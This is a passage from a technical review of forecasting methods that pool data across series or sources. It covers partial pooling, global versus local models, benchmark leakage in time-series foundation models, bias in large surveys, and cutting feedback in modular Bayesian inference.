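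The main scheme of Pesaran and colleagues uses the same weight for every series, since a short record contains little information about the best weight for that series. They also tried separate weights, which depend on each series' noise and on its predictors in the forecast period. Empirical Bayes is closely related, but it shrinks each series' coefficients towards their average before making the forecast, by amounts that do not depend on the predictors in the forecast period. All these methods are quick to compute. For 500 series of 20 periods, Pick and Timmermann found that the combination took about 3.5 times as long as separate regressions, while a full hierarchical Bayes model took more than 1,000 times as long.

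### Simulations

Pesaran and colleagues simulated 100 series with 20, 50 or 100 periods each, repeating every experiment 10,000 times. Each outcome depended on the previous outcome and one other predictor. The settings ranged from the mildest, where only the intercepts differed between series, to the strongest, where all the coefficients differed and the coefficient on the previous outcome varied over a range of width 1.

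The table gives each method's mean squared error as a ratio to that of separate regressions, when the predictors are one standard deviation from their averages. A ratio below 1 means that sharing helped. The combination shown is the version that uses a common weight on own-data and pooled forecasts.

| What differs between series | T | Complete pooling | Fixed effects | Empirical Bayes | Combination |
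|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 20 | 0.744 | 0.752 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| Intercepts only | 100 | 1.065 | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.985 |
| All coefficients, strongly | 20 | 1.049 | 1.388 | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| All coefficients, strongly | 100 | 1.572 | 1.540 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Complete pooling reduced the error by about 25% in the most favourable case and raised it by 57% in the least favourable. The increase was 60% when Pesaran and colleagues also made the slopes on the other predictor correlate with that predictor's values, so this extra correlation mattered much less than the amount of heterogeneity. Fixed effects did well when only the intercepts differed, as the method assumes, and badly when the slopes differed too. Empirical Bayes and the combination never did worse than separate regressions, but with 100 periods they had little to gain because each series' own data were nearly sufficient.

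When the predictors are at their averages, however, complete pooling reduced the error by 18% at T = 20 and roughly matched separate regressions at T = 100, even with strong heterogeneity. A likely reason is that one of the predictors is the previous outcome. A series with a high usual level also has a high previous outcome, so the pooled model can forecast different levels for different series despite having only one intercept.

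### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues then ran two tests on American data. In both, they estimated every model from the latest 60 observations, forecast the next period, and then moved the window forward one period.

The first dataset covered inflation-adjusted house prices in 362 metropolitan areas. The aim was to forecast each area's price change one quarter ahead, 128 times between 1991 and early 2023. The predictors were the previous quarter's price changes in the area itself, neighbouring areas within 100 miles, the wider region and the country.

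The second covered 187 components of the consumer price index. Pesaran and colleagues made up to 599 monthly inflation forecasts for each component, starting in 1973. Each forecast used the component's own inflation one, two and twelve months earlier, a measure of how all the components moved together, and two bond market indicators.

The next table compares each method with separate regressions. "Series improved" is the share of areas or components for which the method had a lower mean squared error over the whole test.

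| Method | House prices: average error | House prices: series improved | Consumer prices: average error | Consumer prices: series improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | −8% | 61% | −12% | 44% |
| Fixed effects | −6% | 59% | −12% | 51% |
| Empirical Bayes | −10% | 94% | −11% | 98% |
| Combination, common weight | −8% | 94% | −7% | 73% |
| Combination, separate weights | −8% | 94% | −10% | 97% |

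For consumer prices, complete pooling had the lowest average error of all the methods, yet it made forecasts worse for more than half of the components. This can happen because series with large errors dominate the average. For example, if pooling ten series cuts the squared error of one volatile series from 100 to 80 and raises that of each of the others from 2 to 3, the average falls by about 9%, from 11.8 to 10.7, even though nine of the ten forecasts get worse.

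Complete pooling is therefore a reasonable choice for minimizing total squared error over all 187 components, but someone who needs a forecast for only one component, and knows nothing else about it, would more likely than not do better with that component's own data. In tests on each component, complete pooling was significantly more accurate than separate regressions for 35 components and significantly less accurate for 60. Empirical Bayes was significantly more accurate than separate regressions for 134 components and significantly less accurate for none.

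Empirical Bayes had an average improvement about one percentage point smaller than complete pooling, but it improved the forecasts for almost every component. It was never the least accurate of the eight methods for any component, whereas complete pooling was the least accurate for 40% of them and the most accurate for 20%. Pick and Timmermann note that a forecaster who mainly wants to avoid a very poor forecast for any one series should minimise the largest loss instead of the average. They also caution against averaging squared errors across series that are not in comparable units. Percentage errors are an alternative, but they can become very large when outcomes are close to zero, as monthly inflation often is.

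The contrast was smaller for house prices, where complete pooling reduced both the average error and the error in most areas. But when the predictors implied a price change close to the area's recent average, complete pooling had a 16% higher error than separate regressions, so its whole gain came from other quarters. Empirical Bayes still reduced the error by about 4% in the near-average quarters, though it helped in only 52% of areas.

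These tests are good evidence for partial pooling when each series has 60 observations. They all used the same window length, so they cannot show how the ranking would change with shorter or longer records. The simulations are a better guide to that.

### No method is best for every panel

Wang, Zhang and Paap (2019), in *To pool or not to pool*, compared estimators for panels with long records and concluded that none is always best. They proposed an estimator that averages estimates with different degrees of pooling, choosing the weights to balance lower variance against bias. It did best except in extreme conditions, where it still performed well. They used it to forecast the cost of insuring government bonds against default.

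According to Pick and Timmermann's summary of the simulations, averaging worked well when the predictors explained most of the variation in the outcome and the weights came from a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. When the predictors explained less, Swamy's 1970 estimator for series with randomly varying coefficients did better. Pesaran and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues did not allow for past outcomes as predictors or for correlated heterogeneity, so the results may not carry over to models with those features.

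Earlier studies of real data had also disagreed. Pick and Timmermann list several in which complete pooling did better than separate regressions. In a study of international migration, however, fixed effects and hierarchical Bayes did better than complete pooling. In another, on economic growth in the United States and European countries, pooling worked better for some countries and separate regressions for others. This difference between countries is a reason to consider choosing a separate group of sources for each target instead of pooling every series.

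## Training one flexible model on many series

In a pooled regression, every shop has the same coefficients, so a price cut changes every shop's forecast in the same way. A more flexible function can treat shops differently even though they share all its parameters, because it can infer what kind of shop each one is from its history.

A retailer with 1,000 products can forecast sales with 1,000 *local models*, one per series, or with one *global model*, a single function that takes a product's past sales and forecasts its future sales. Using a global model is complete pooling, but the forecasts can differ a great deal between products because their past sales do.

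### One function can replace many

In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) proved that for any set of local forecasts, there is a global function that gives exactly the same forecasts, even if the series are not alike. The function could be a table listing each series' full history beside the forecast from its local model. Two series with identical histories cause no conflict, because a local method uses only the series' history and would give both the same forecast.

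This isn't true of regression in general. Suppose a single model predicts sales of ice cream and umbrellas from the temperature alone. On a 30°C day, the input is the same for both products, but the correct forecasts differ. Adding each product's own past sales to the inputs solves the problem.

The result can also fail when a model uses only the most recent observations, as many do. Suppose that two shops each sold 100 loaves two weeks ago and 110 last week. Shop A's sales have been growing by 10 a week (90, 100, 110), so its local model doubles last week's figure and subtracts the one before, which gives a forecast of 120. Shop B's sales alternate (110, 100, 110), so its local model repeats the figure from two weeks ago and forecasts 100. Each local model needs only two weeks of data, but a global model limited to two weeks receives the same input for both shops, so it has to give them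 the same forecast.

With three weeks of data, a global model can match both local models using one simple rule:

forecast = last week + two weeks ago − three weeks ago.

This gives 110 + 100 − 90 = 120 for shop A and 110 + 100 − 110 = 100 for shop B. It also works for any other series that grows by a constant amount or alternates between two values. A global model may therefore need to use more past values than any single local model to match a varied set of them.

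The proof shows only that a suitable function exists and, as Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020) note in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, doesn't provide a way to construct one. The table, for example, requires already having the local forecasts. The proof also doesn't show whether a forecaster can find a good global function from the available data.

### Why a global model can be more complex

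Montero-Manso and Hyndman approached that question by comparing how badly the two kinds of model can overfit, meaning how much larger their error can be on new data than on the data used to fit them. Suppose there are K independent series, each with the equivalent of N independent observations, and all errors lie between 0 and 1. The forecaster either picks a local model for each series from h candidate functions, or picks one global function from g candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error on new data, averaged over the series, exceeds the average training error by less than

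√[(K log h + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)] for local models, and

√[(log g + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)] for a global model.

The more functions a forecaster can choose from, the more likely one of them fits the training data by luck. Choosing one of h functions separately for each of K series gives hᴷ possible combinations, and the logarithm of that number, K log h, measures the complexity of the local approach. This complexity grows in proportion to the number of series, which cancels the benefit of the extra data. A global forecaster chooses one function for all the series, so its complexity doesn't grow with K, and the margin allowed for overfitting keeps shrinking as series are added.

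For example, with N = 100, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 candidate functions for each model, local or global, the margin for one series is 0.23 under both approaches. With 1,000 series, it falls to 0.19 for the local models and 0.007 for the global model. Even with a trillion candidate functions, the global model's margin for those 1,000 series would be only 0.013.

A global model can therefore be much more complex than any single local model and still overfit less. An autoregression predicts a series from a weighted sum of its past values, or *lags*, with one coefficient for each lag. The two margins are equal when the global autoregression has as many lags as all the local ones combined.

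However, these are loose upper limits, and a smaller margin doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The global model may have a larger training error, because one function has to fit every series. If the forecaster cares about only one series and uses the same candidate functions either way, the local model has the better guarantee, since it can fit that series at least as closely. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for many collections, such as the sales of shops in the same recession.

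### Results on standard collections

Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared simple global models, mainly a linear autoregression, with automatic local methods. The local methods included ARIMA, which predicts from past values and past forecast errors, and exponential smoothing, which gives older observations less weight. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a method's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the training data.

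On 617 monthly series from the M1 forecasting competition, a single global autoregression with 25 lags was more accurate than every local method tested. It had 25 coefficients, compared with about 1,600 across all the local ARIMA models. Its error fell by almost 30% when the number of lags rose from 12 to 13. The global model picked up the yearly pattern from the data, while the local methods needed the forecaster to specify the length of the season. On the 23,000 yearly series of the M4 competition, a global model with 24 coefficients, using 12 lags and their squares, had a MASE of 3.01, which would have placed second in the competition.

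On the M3 competition's 1,428 monthly series, the linear global model was much less accurate than the local methods, and a neural network nearly matched them. The shortest series limited how many lags the models could use. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman dropped the shorter series and added lags, the linear model beat the local methods, as it did on nearly all the other collections. They plotted the error for every possible number of lags, but a forecaster would have to choose one in advance. Using many lags would usually have been a good choice, although it made forecasts worse for car parts and for the profits of individual retail products.

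The local models usually fitted the training data better than the global ones, but their errors rose more on new data. Overfitting was therefore a bigger problem for the local models than being too simple.

The hardest test combined all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly. The shortest series limited the global models to 12 lags. The table gives the error when forecasting one period ahead.

| Method | MASE |
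|---|---|
| Local ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 0.764 |
| One linear model for all series | 0.928 |
| One linear model per frequency | 0.856 |
| One neural network for all series | 0.815 |
| One neural network per frequency | 0.763 |
| One neural network for all series, with added information | 0.760 |

The plain global models were clearly worse than the local ones, even though the theorem guarantees that an equally good global function exists. One likely reason is the two-bakeries problem, since 12 recent values may not be enough to tell an hourly series from a yearly one. A single network slightly outperformed the local methods when it was given more information, including the frequency and other features of each series (last row).

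### Grouping the series

Grouping series and fitting one model to each group falls between using local models and using a global one. A simple way to do this is to group series by frequency. More groups make the whole set of models more flexible, but each model has less data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that splitting the M4 monthly series into ten random groups made the linear model more accurate, even though each of the ten models had only a tenth of the data. Series in a random group are no more alike than those in the whole collection, so the improvement must have come from the extra flexibility.

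Godahewa and colleagues tested how much more a forecaster gains by grouping similar series. They sorted the series by features such as trend and variance into two groups, then three, and so on up to seven. They fitted a model to each group and averaged the six resulting forecasts for each series, so that the average did not depend on a single grouping. The next table shows the results for linear autoregressions as percentage errors, with each miss divided by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

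| Monthly series | Local ARIMA | Local exponential smoothing | Global, no grouping | Global, random groups | Global, similar groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 14.25 | 14.14 | 14.36 | 14.27 | 13.91 |
| M4 | 13.08 | 13.53 | 13.77 | 13.73 | 13.00 |

Grouping similar series made the global model more accurate than both local methods. Random groups helped very little, perhaps because Godahewa and colleagues had already fitted separate models to six subject areas, such as finance and industry.

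The benefit of grouping also depends on the model. Godahewa and colleagues describe their data on daily visits to 997 Wikipedia pages as a homogeneous collection. Grouping these series slightly raised the error of a recurrent neural network, from 46.5% to about 47%, but cut the error of the linear model from 132% to about 90%. The linear model was still far less accurate than the network, but its improvement suggests that the pages were not similar enough for a single linear rule.

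Combining global and local forecasts sometimes reduced error more than grouping the series did. On the M4 monthly series, a recurrent network had an error of 14.2% without grouping and 13.5% with the best grouping. Averaging the ungrouped network's forecasts with those of the two local methods reduced the error to 12.7%.

### Influenza forecasts from three kinds of data

A global model can also learn from series that measure related things in different ways. One example is *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an entry in the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It forecast the weekly number of hospital admissions with confirmed influenza in each state. Hospitals began reporting these figures nationally in 2020, and there was very little influenza in the first two years of the pandemic, so the record contained only one typical season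 by the start of the 2023/24 season.

Ray and colleagues added two sources with longer histories: influenza admission rates from a selected set of hospitals, and an estimate of the share of outpatient visits due to influenza. They converted the three signals to similar scales and trained one model on all of them, using data for states, multi-state regions and the whole country. The model used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs included the recent level and trend of the series, the week of the season, the population, and labels for the location and signal.

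The other series served only as training examples. The model had learned from past seasons in Michigan how an outbreak tends to develop, but its forecast for Ohio did not use Michigan's figures for that week.

Flusion averaged this model with two others and was the most accurate entry of the season. Ray and colleagues then retrained the gradient boosting model on less data to find out which sources mattered. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to a range of predicted values, with lower scores being better.

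| Training data | Score | Share of outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Three signals, all locations together | 30.3 | 94.7% |
| Three signals, each state separately | 37.8 | 89.1% |
| Hospital admissions only, all locations together | 41.5 | 83.8% |
| No model: latest value carried forward | 48.5 | 88.8% |

Training the model separately for each state raised its score by 25%, and removing the two additional signals raised it by 37%. Either change would have made the model less accurate than the challenge's combination of all entries, which scored 35.5. The model's intervals were also too narrow when it had less data.

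The flexible model was better only because it had the additional data. When both were trained on hospital admissions alone, a linear autoregression with the same coefficients for every state scored 39.5, better than the 41.5 for gradient boosting. Ray and colleagues had corrected the two longer records for changes in testing and for other illnesses with similar symptoms, but the model scored slightly better without these corrections, at 29.1.

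These results cover one season in one country. Ray and colleagues also caution that relying on a long record of ordinary seasons could affect the model's performance in a pandemic.

### Foundation models and the problem of testing them

*Time-series foundation models* extend global training to a huge collection of series from many fields. Developers train a large neural network on the collection, and users then give it the history of their own series as input, without refitting its parameters. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has about 330 million parameters. Its training data contain more than a trillion observations, including Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series.

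These models are hard to test fairly because developers and testers draw on the same public archives. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through the training and testing of 22 models. Only 6% had never been used to train any model. For example, Lag-Llama's developers trained it on a set of Australian electricity records that the developers of two other models, Chronos and TimesFM, used as a test.

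Meyer and colleagues call this overlap *direct leakage*. In *indirect leakage*, the training data include related series from the test period. For example, training on German share prices from early 2020 can help a model "forecast" American share prices for the same weeks, because both reflect the pandemic crash. A forecaster predicting next month has no such help, because no data from next month exist yet.

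*TS-ICL* (2026) reports that the training data of Moirai 2.0 overlap with 28% of the tasks in fev-bench, a popular benchmark, compared with 10% for TimesFM 2.5 and zero for Chronos-2.

Leakage measurably affects accuracy in some cases. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers retrained Moirai without data from the benchmark. The original version had scored better than the retrained one on most of the affected datasets, especially for forecasts further ahead. In another experiment, adding related series from the test period to a small network's training data changed its error by about 12% on average.

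Yang and colleagues found no sign that direct leakage had helped Chronos forecast rainfall. They compared its forecasts for American rain gauges in its training data with its forecasts for nearby gauges that were not. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on, but so did five models that had apparently trained on neither group, which suggests that those gauges were harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues put the largest plausible advantage from leakage at 5–6% of the model's loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the actual rainfall. This estimate excludes any benefit from training on neighbouring gauges that recorded the same storms, since both groups shared it.

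To find out how much repetition makes leakage matter, Yang and colleagues then trained several models further on data containing a known number of copies of certain series. The larger of two Chronos models began to forecast the copied series noticeably better after about 8 to 10 repetitions, and the smaller one after 20. Chronos was probably trained on each day of the gauge records only about once in its original training. TimesFM improved after about 10 repetitions, and it was the only model to show clear gains from both near-copies and blends with other series, so indirect leakage may be a greater concern for it.

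### Where foundation models do better, and where they don't

One way to avoid leakage is to test models on events that haven't happened yet. *LiveHouse-TS*, by Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), collects forecasts for 17 public datasets, including weather, traffic and financial prices, before the outcomes are known. Foundation models forecast the new data well, but their ranking differed greatly from the rankings on older benchmarks. Leakage may not be the only reason, since rankings also depend on which datasets are used. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could make 46% of the models tested look best by choosing four datasets that suited each one.

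Another way is to generate new series. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) created 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 24 to 200 observations in each. They compared TimesFM-3's forecasts for the next 12 periods with those from ARIMA, exponential smoothing and other local methods, which are fitted to each series separately. For each combination of process and length, they divided each method's error by the best method's error. The ratio for TimesFM-3 was never above 1.31, whereas every local method had a ratio of at least 2.2 for at least one combination.

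The local methods did worst on monthly data covering only two years. The automatic procedures were given the 12-month season length but did not have enough data to fit a seasonal pattern, so they selected models without one. TimesFM-3 could use seasonal patterns from its training data. Excluding these cases, ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62.

With at least four years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than the foundation model TimesFM-3. This comparison favours ARIMA because the process has exactly the form that ARIMA assumes, but it also means that training on other series is a poor substitute for a correct model and enough data from the target series.

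TimesFM-3 had no advantage over simple benchmarks for products that sell only occasionally. It was also less reliable at longer horizons. For one process, in which growth slows until the series levels off, TimesFM-3 and two other foundation models wrongly forecast a decline 25 to 48 periods ahead. For the other processes, ARIMA had a smaller worst-case error than TimesFM-3 over that range. At 12 periods, TimesFM-3 had a low worst-case error, but the other four foundation models in the study did not.

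The differences were smaller on real data. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, TimesFM-3 did about as well as the entries ranked fifth to seventh, and worse than the top four. Ebrahim and colleagues also tested it on 101 macroeconomic series, using observations more recent than its documented training data, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and the local methods.

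## How a large biased source can outweigh a small accurate one

Adding data from a source reduces random error but not the source's bias, so an estimate that relies on a very large source can be precise and still wrong.

### Where a wrong model settles

Forecasters often fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. If the model is correct, the estimate approaches the true values as the data grow. A misspecified model has no true values, but its estimate usually still approaches a pseudo-true value, as in the example of the straight line fitted to electricity demand. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982) gives the conditions for this.

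Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows where this value lies. Suppose the data come from a distribution g, while the model with parameter θ gives them the distribution f(x|θ). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

D(θ) = the average of log[g(x)/f(x|θ)] over data drawn from g.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(θ) between the data's distribution and the model's is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. With enough data, the average log-likelihood approaches a constant minus D(θ), so maximising the likelihood means minimising D(θ). The pseudo-true value is the θ that brings the model closest to the data, as measured by D(θ).

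Complete pooling creates a misspecified model whenever the target and the source have different means, because the model allows only one. If both populations are normal with the same variance, and a share p of the observations comes from the source, the pseudo-true value is

(1 − p) × target mean + p × source mean.

This compromise depends on how many observations happened to come from each population. Fitting different models that share a parameter also produces a compromise, though the weights are more complicated.

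In the earlier two-sample example, the forecaster had 10 observations from the target and 90 from a source, all with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what happens as the number of source observations increases, if the source's true mean differs from the target's by 5. The 95% interval is calculated in the usual way, as if all the observations came from a single population.

| Source observations | Bias of pooled estimate | 95% interval | Mean squared error | Best weight on source |
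|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.5 | ±1.96 | 21.25 | 0.277 |
| 990 | 4.95 | ±0.62 | 24.6 | 0.285 |
| 99,990 | 5.00 | ±0.06 | 25.0 | 0.286 |

With 990 source observations, the pooled estimate is off by about eight times its stated margin of error. The target's own ten observations give a much wider interval, ±6.2, but that interval contains the true mean 95% of the time. The best weight on the source hardly changes as the source grows, but complete pooling raises it from 0.9 to 0.9999.

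The lecture notes also derive the *sandwich estimator*, a formula for standard errors that remains valid when the model is wrong. It doesn't help here because it corrects the interval's width but not its centre. With 990 source observations, it would widen the interval by only about 0.1%.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

In early 2021, two large surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Delphi–Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the results with official counts of people who had received a first dose.

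By mid-May, Delphi–Facebook overestimated the vaccinated share by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. Even if the official count was off by 5%, the overestimates were at least 14 and 11 points. A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had about 1,000 responses per wave but was off by only 4.2 points. Its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

When about half the population is vaccinated, a random sample of nine people has a typical error of about 17 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues therefore estimated that the Delphi–Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April. The effective sample size is the size of a random sample with the same mean squared error as the survey.

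The error came partly from who answered the surveys. Adults without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and Delphi–Facebook underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points even after weighting by age and gender. Weighting by education and race would have helped, but Household Pulse weighted by both and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Its respondents must therefore have differed from other people in ways its weights did not capture, possibly including politics.

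The surveys' errors grew from only a few points in January, so the surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A constant bias would have cancelled out in that comparison. The surveys ranked the states poorly in March, when their rank correlations with the official ranking were about 0.3, although these rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 by May.

The pattern was similar in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a Facebook-based survey with a smaller one by the polling firm CVoter. The Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses and an average error of 37 points, while the CVoter survey had 2,700 responses and an average error of 14 points. An error of 14 points is still large, so a forecaster can't assume that the smaller source is accurate. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys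 missed the official vaccination rate by more than their margins of error.

### Why size helps so little

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that explains these results. If a dataset covers n members of a population of N, then

sample average − population average = ρ × √[(N − n)/n] × σ.

The first factor, ρ, measures the quality of the data. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and whether that person is in the data. The middle factor measures the amount of data. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the values across the population, and measures how hard the problem is.

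To derive the identity, let R equal 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let f = n/N. The error equals the covariance between R and the quantity of interest, divided by f. R has a standard deviation of √[f(1 − f)], so the covariance is ρσ√[f(1 − f)], and dividing it by f gives the formula. This is only algebra, so it holds for any dataset in which the recorded values are correct.

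In a simple random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N in size, so the population size cancels out and the error is about σ/√n for small samples from large populations. When people select themselves into the data, ρ need not be that small. The United States has roughly 255 million adults, so the middle factor for 250,000 responses is about 32. With σ = 0.5, a correlation of just 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey gives an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

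Meng applied the identity to a large survey about the 2016 presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in the survey. With a correlation of that size, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Responses from half of eligible voters, about 115 million people, would only match the accuracy of a random sample of 40,000.

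Meng therefore advises giving small, high-quality sources much more weight than their size suggests, and the best weights in the two-sample example fit this advice. But the identity doesn't provide those weights, because calculating ρ requires knowing the population average. A forecaster could estimate ρ from past cases whose true values later became known, but ρ can change. It rose during the spring of 2021 in both large vaccination surveys, so a correction based on the early months would have been too small.

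### When bias affects only some parameters

A biased source may still be reliable about part of what the forecaster wants to know. Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, used two kinds of records to predict where 36 species of eucalypt grow in southeastern Australia. The more reliable records came from surveyors who noted which species were present at 32,612 sites, but four of the species turned up at fewer than 20 sites. The other records were chance sightings, on average 764 per species, which came disproportionately from places that people visit. The model estimated that a tree near Sydney was about 10,000 times as likely to enter these records as one in rugged country inland.

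The model for one species is

log(density of sightings) = (α + βx) + (γ + δz).

The first bracket describes how densely the trees grow, which depends on environmental variables x such as rainfall. The second describes the chance that someone records a tree, which depends on variables z such as distance from a road.

Sightings alone cannot separate α from γ. If there were twice as many trees and each had half the chance of being recorded, the sightings would look the same, no matter how many were collected. Sightings can therefore show where a species is relatively common, but not how common it is overall. Survey data don't depend on γ or δ, so they can be used to estimate α.

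A forecaster can in principle estimate β from the sightings, but only if x and z vary separately. Rainfall, for example, might be low both near roads and far from them, which makes its effect easy to distinguish from that of access. But the daily temperature range depends closely on distance from the coast, where most people live, so the sightings provide little information about its effect unless the forecaster already knows the recording bias.

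Fithian and colleagues estimated that bias by assuming that δ is the same for all 36 species. If people rarely visit a valley, they will miss every species there in roughly the same proportion. The survey data show where each species grows, and comparing them with the sightings provides an estimate of δ. The model can then use the bias estimated from common species to correct the sightings of a rare one. Each species keeps its own α, β and γ. The separate γ mattered because people seemed to put more effort into recording rare species.

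To test the model, Fithian and colleagues divided the region into blocks of about 31 by 37 kilometres, withheld whole blocks, and predicted the survey results there. The table shows the results when the model had survey data from 1,000 sites for the species being predicted. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random site with the species above a random site without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The averages cover the 23 species with published scores.

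| Species | Its survey data only | Its survey data and sightings | Both kinds of data for all 36 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. deanei* | 0.811 | 0.855 | 0.906 |
| *E. punctata* | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| *E. piperita* | 0.889 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| *E. sieberi* | 0.857 | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| Average of 23 species | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.905 |

Adding a species' own sightings improved the predictions for 16 species and worsened them for five, most of all for *E. piperita* and *E. sieberi*. Pooling data from all the species improved on survey data alone for 21 of the 23, and the other two lost at most 0.003. Pooling probably helped more because one species' data were often too few to estimate the recording bias well.

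The assumption of a shared δ did not hold exactly, since *E. punctata* had more coastal sightings than the shared bias could explain, perhaps because it grows close to Sydney. The pooled model still ranked sites for that species about as well without any of its survey data as with all of them. Predicting the actual probability of finding the tree at a site would still require some of its survey data.

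### Modelling the bias

Fithian and colleagues could estimate the bias because they had both kinds of data for many species. A forecaster with one target and one source can also add a bias term, but has much less information about its size. *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which the target data have mean θ₁ and the source data have mean θ₁ + θ₂, where θ₂ is the bias. If the forecaster places no limits on θ₂, any gap between the averages could be bias, so the source data have no effect on the estimate of θ₁.

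To learn from the source, the forecaster has to assume something about the bias, for example that it comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. In the two-sample example with 990 source observations, the weight on the source is then

10/(10 + 0.1 + τ²).

If the true bias is 5, setting τ to 5 gives a mean squared error of 7.15, compared with 10 for the own-data estimate. Setting τ to 10 is too cautious, but the error is still only 8.5. Setting it to 1 gives an error of 20.5, almost as large as the error from complete pooling. In this example, overestimating the bias increases the error much less than underestimating it does.

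A bias term can also have the wrong form. If Fithian and colleagues had left out a variable that affects where people look for trees, the model might have attributed its effect to rainfall or temperature. Adding variables reduces this risk but makes the estimates noisier.

### Cutting feedback

Another remedy is to stop the suspect data from influencing the trusted part of the model. Statisticians use the term *module* for a part of a model that has its own data. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2023) includes an example with two modules. The first uses surveys to estimate the share of women with high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV) in each of 13 countries. The second regresses cervical cancer rates on those shares.

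A standard Bayesian analysis fits both modules together and produces a *posterior distribution*, which describes how plausible each parameter value is given all the data. Because the HPV shares appear in both modules, the cancer data affect their estimates. If a country's cancer rate doesn't fit the regression, the model can reduce the mismatch by changing the country's estimated HPV share. This adjustment is useful when the regression is right, but here the regression is misspecified, so the adjustment distorts the estimated shares and makes the relationship between HPV and cancer hard to interpret.

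*Cutting feedback* prevents this. The forecaster first estimates the HPV shares from the surveys alone, then draws many plausible sets of shares and fits the cancer regression to each. Combining the results gives the *cut posterior*. Uncertainty about the shares carries over into the regression, but the cancer data cannot change the estimated shares. The forecaster must know which module to trust, and the method offers no protection if the first module is wrong.

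Cutting feedback from the source also discards information. In the two-sample example, it leaves only the own-data estimate. Frazier and Nott proved that when misspecification is too mild for tests to detect reliably, the cut posterior has less bias than the full posterior but usually more variance. As before, a compromise between the two can do better than either.

Statisticians call such compromises *semi-modular inference*. Frazier and Nott's version is a weighted average of the two posteriors. For a single parameter, the weight on the full posterior is

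(variance of cut posterior − variance of full posterior)/(difference between their means)²,

with a maximum of 1. In the two-sample example with 990 source observations, the variances are 10 and 0.1. If the two estimates differ by 5, the full posterior gets a weight of about 0.4, and if they differ by 10, about 0.1.

They tested this rule on simulated data with 100 trusted observations and 1,000 suspect ones, of which up to 90% came from a shifted distribution. The full posterior was more accurate than the cut posterior when few observations were shifted, and less accurate when many were. The combination was more accurate than the cut posterior at every proportion tested, although with one parameter its advantage had almost disappeared at 90%. With one or two parameters, the combination must become less accurate than the cut posterior at some larger bias, for the same reason that Stein's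 result requires at least three means.

Another form of semi-modular inference reduces the influence of each suspect observation by raising the suspect module's likelihood to a power γ between 0 and 1. The result ranges from the cut posterior at γ = 0 to the full posterior at γ = 1. In the two-sample example with a bias of 5, the best γ is about 0.004, so the 990 source observations together count as about four target observations. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) describes this method and extends it to models with many modules, each of which can have its own γ.

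The forecaster still has to choose γ. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats it as another unknown to estimate. Jacob and colleagues recommend choosing between cut and full posteriors by how well they predict held-out data, but the best choice can depend on which data are predicted. Distorted HPV shares might predict cancer rates better than accurate ones, because the distortion compensates for the faulty regression. Someone who only wants to forecast cancer rates may accept this, but for someone who needs the HPV shares themselves, Jacob and colleagues suggest first finding the method that best predicts the HPV survey data, then comparing ways of fitting the cancer regression.

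A compromise also makes it harder to state a margin of error. In Frazier and Nott's analysis of mild misspecification, only the cut posterior gives intervals for the shared parameters that contain the truth as often as they should. A forecaster might therefore use the compromise for the estimate but report the wider interval from the trusted data.

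## Estimating a parameter that several wrong models share

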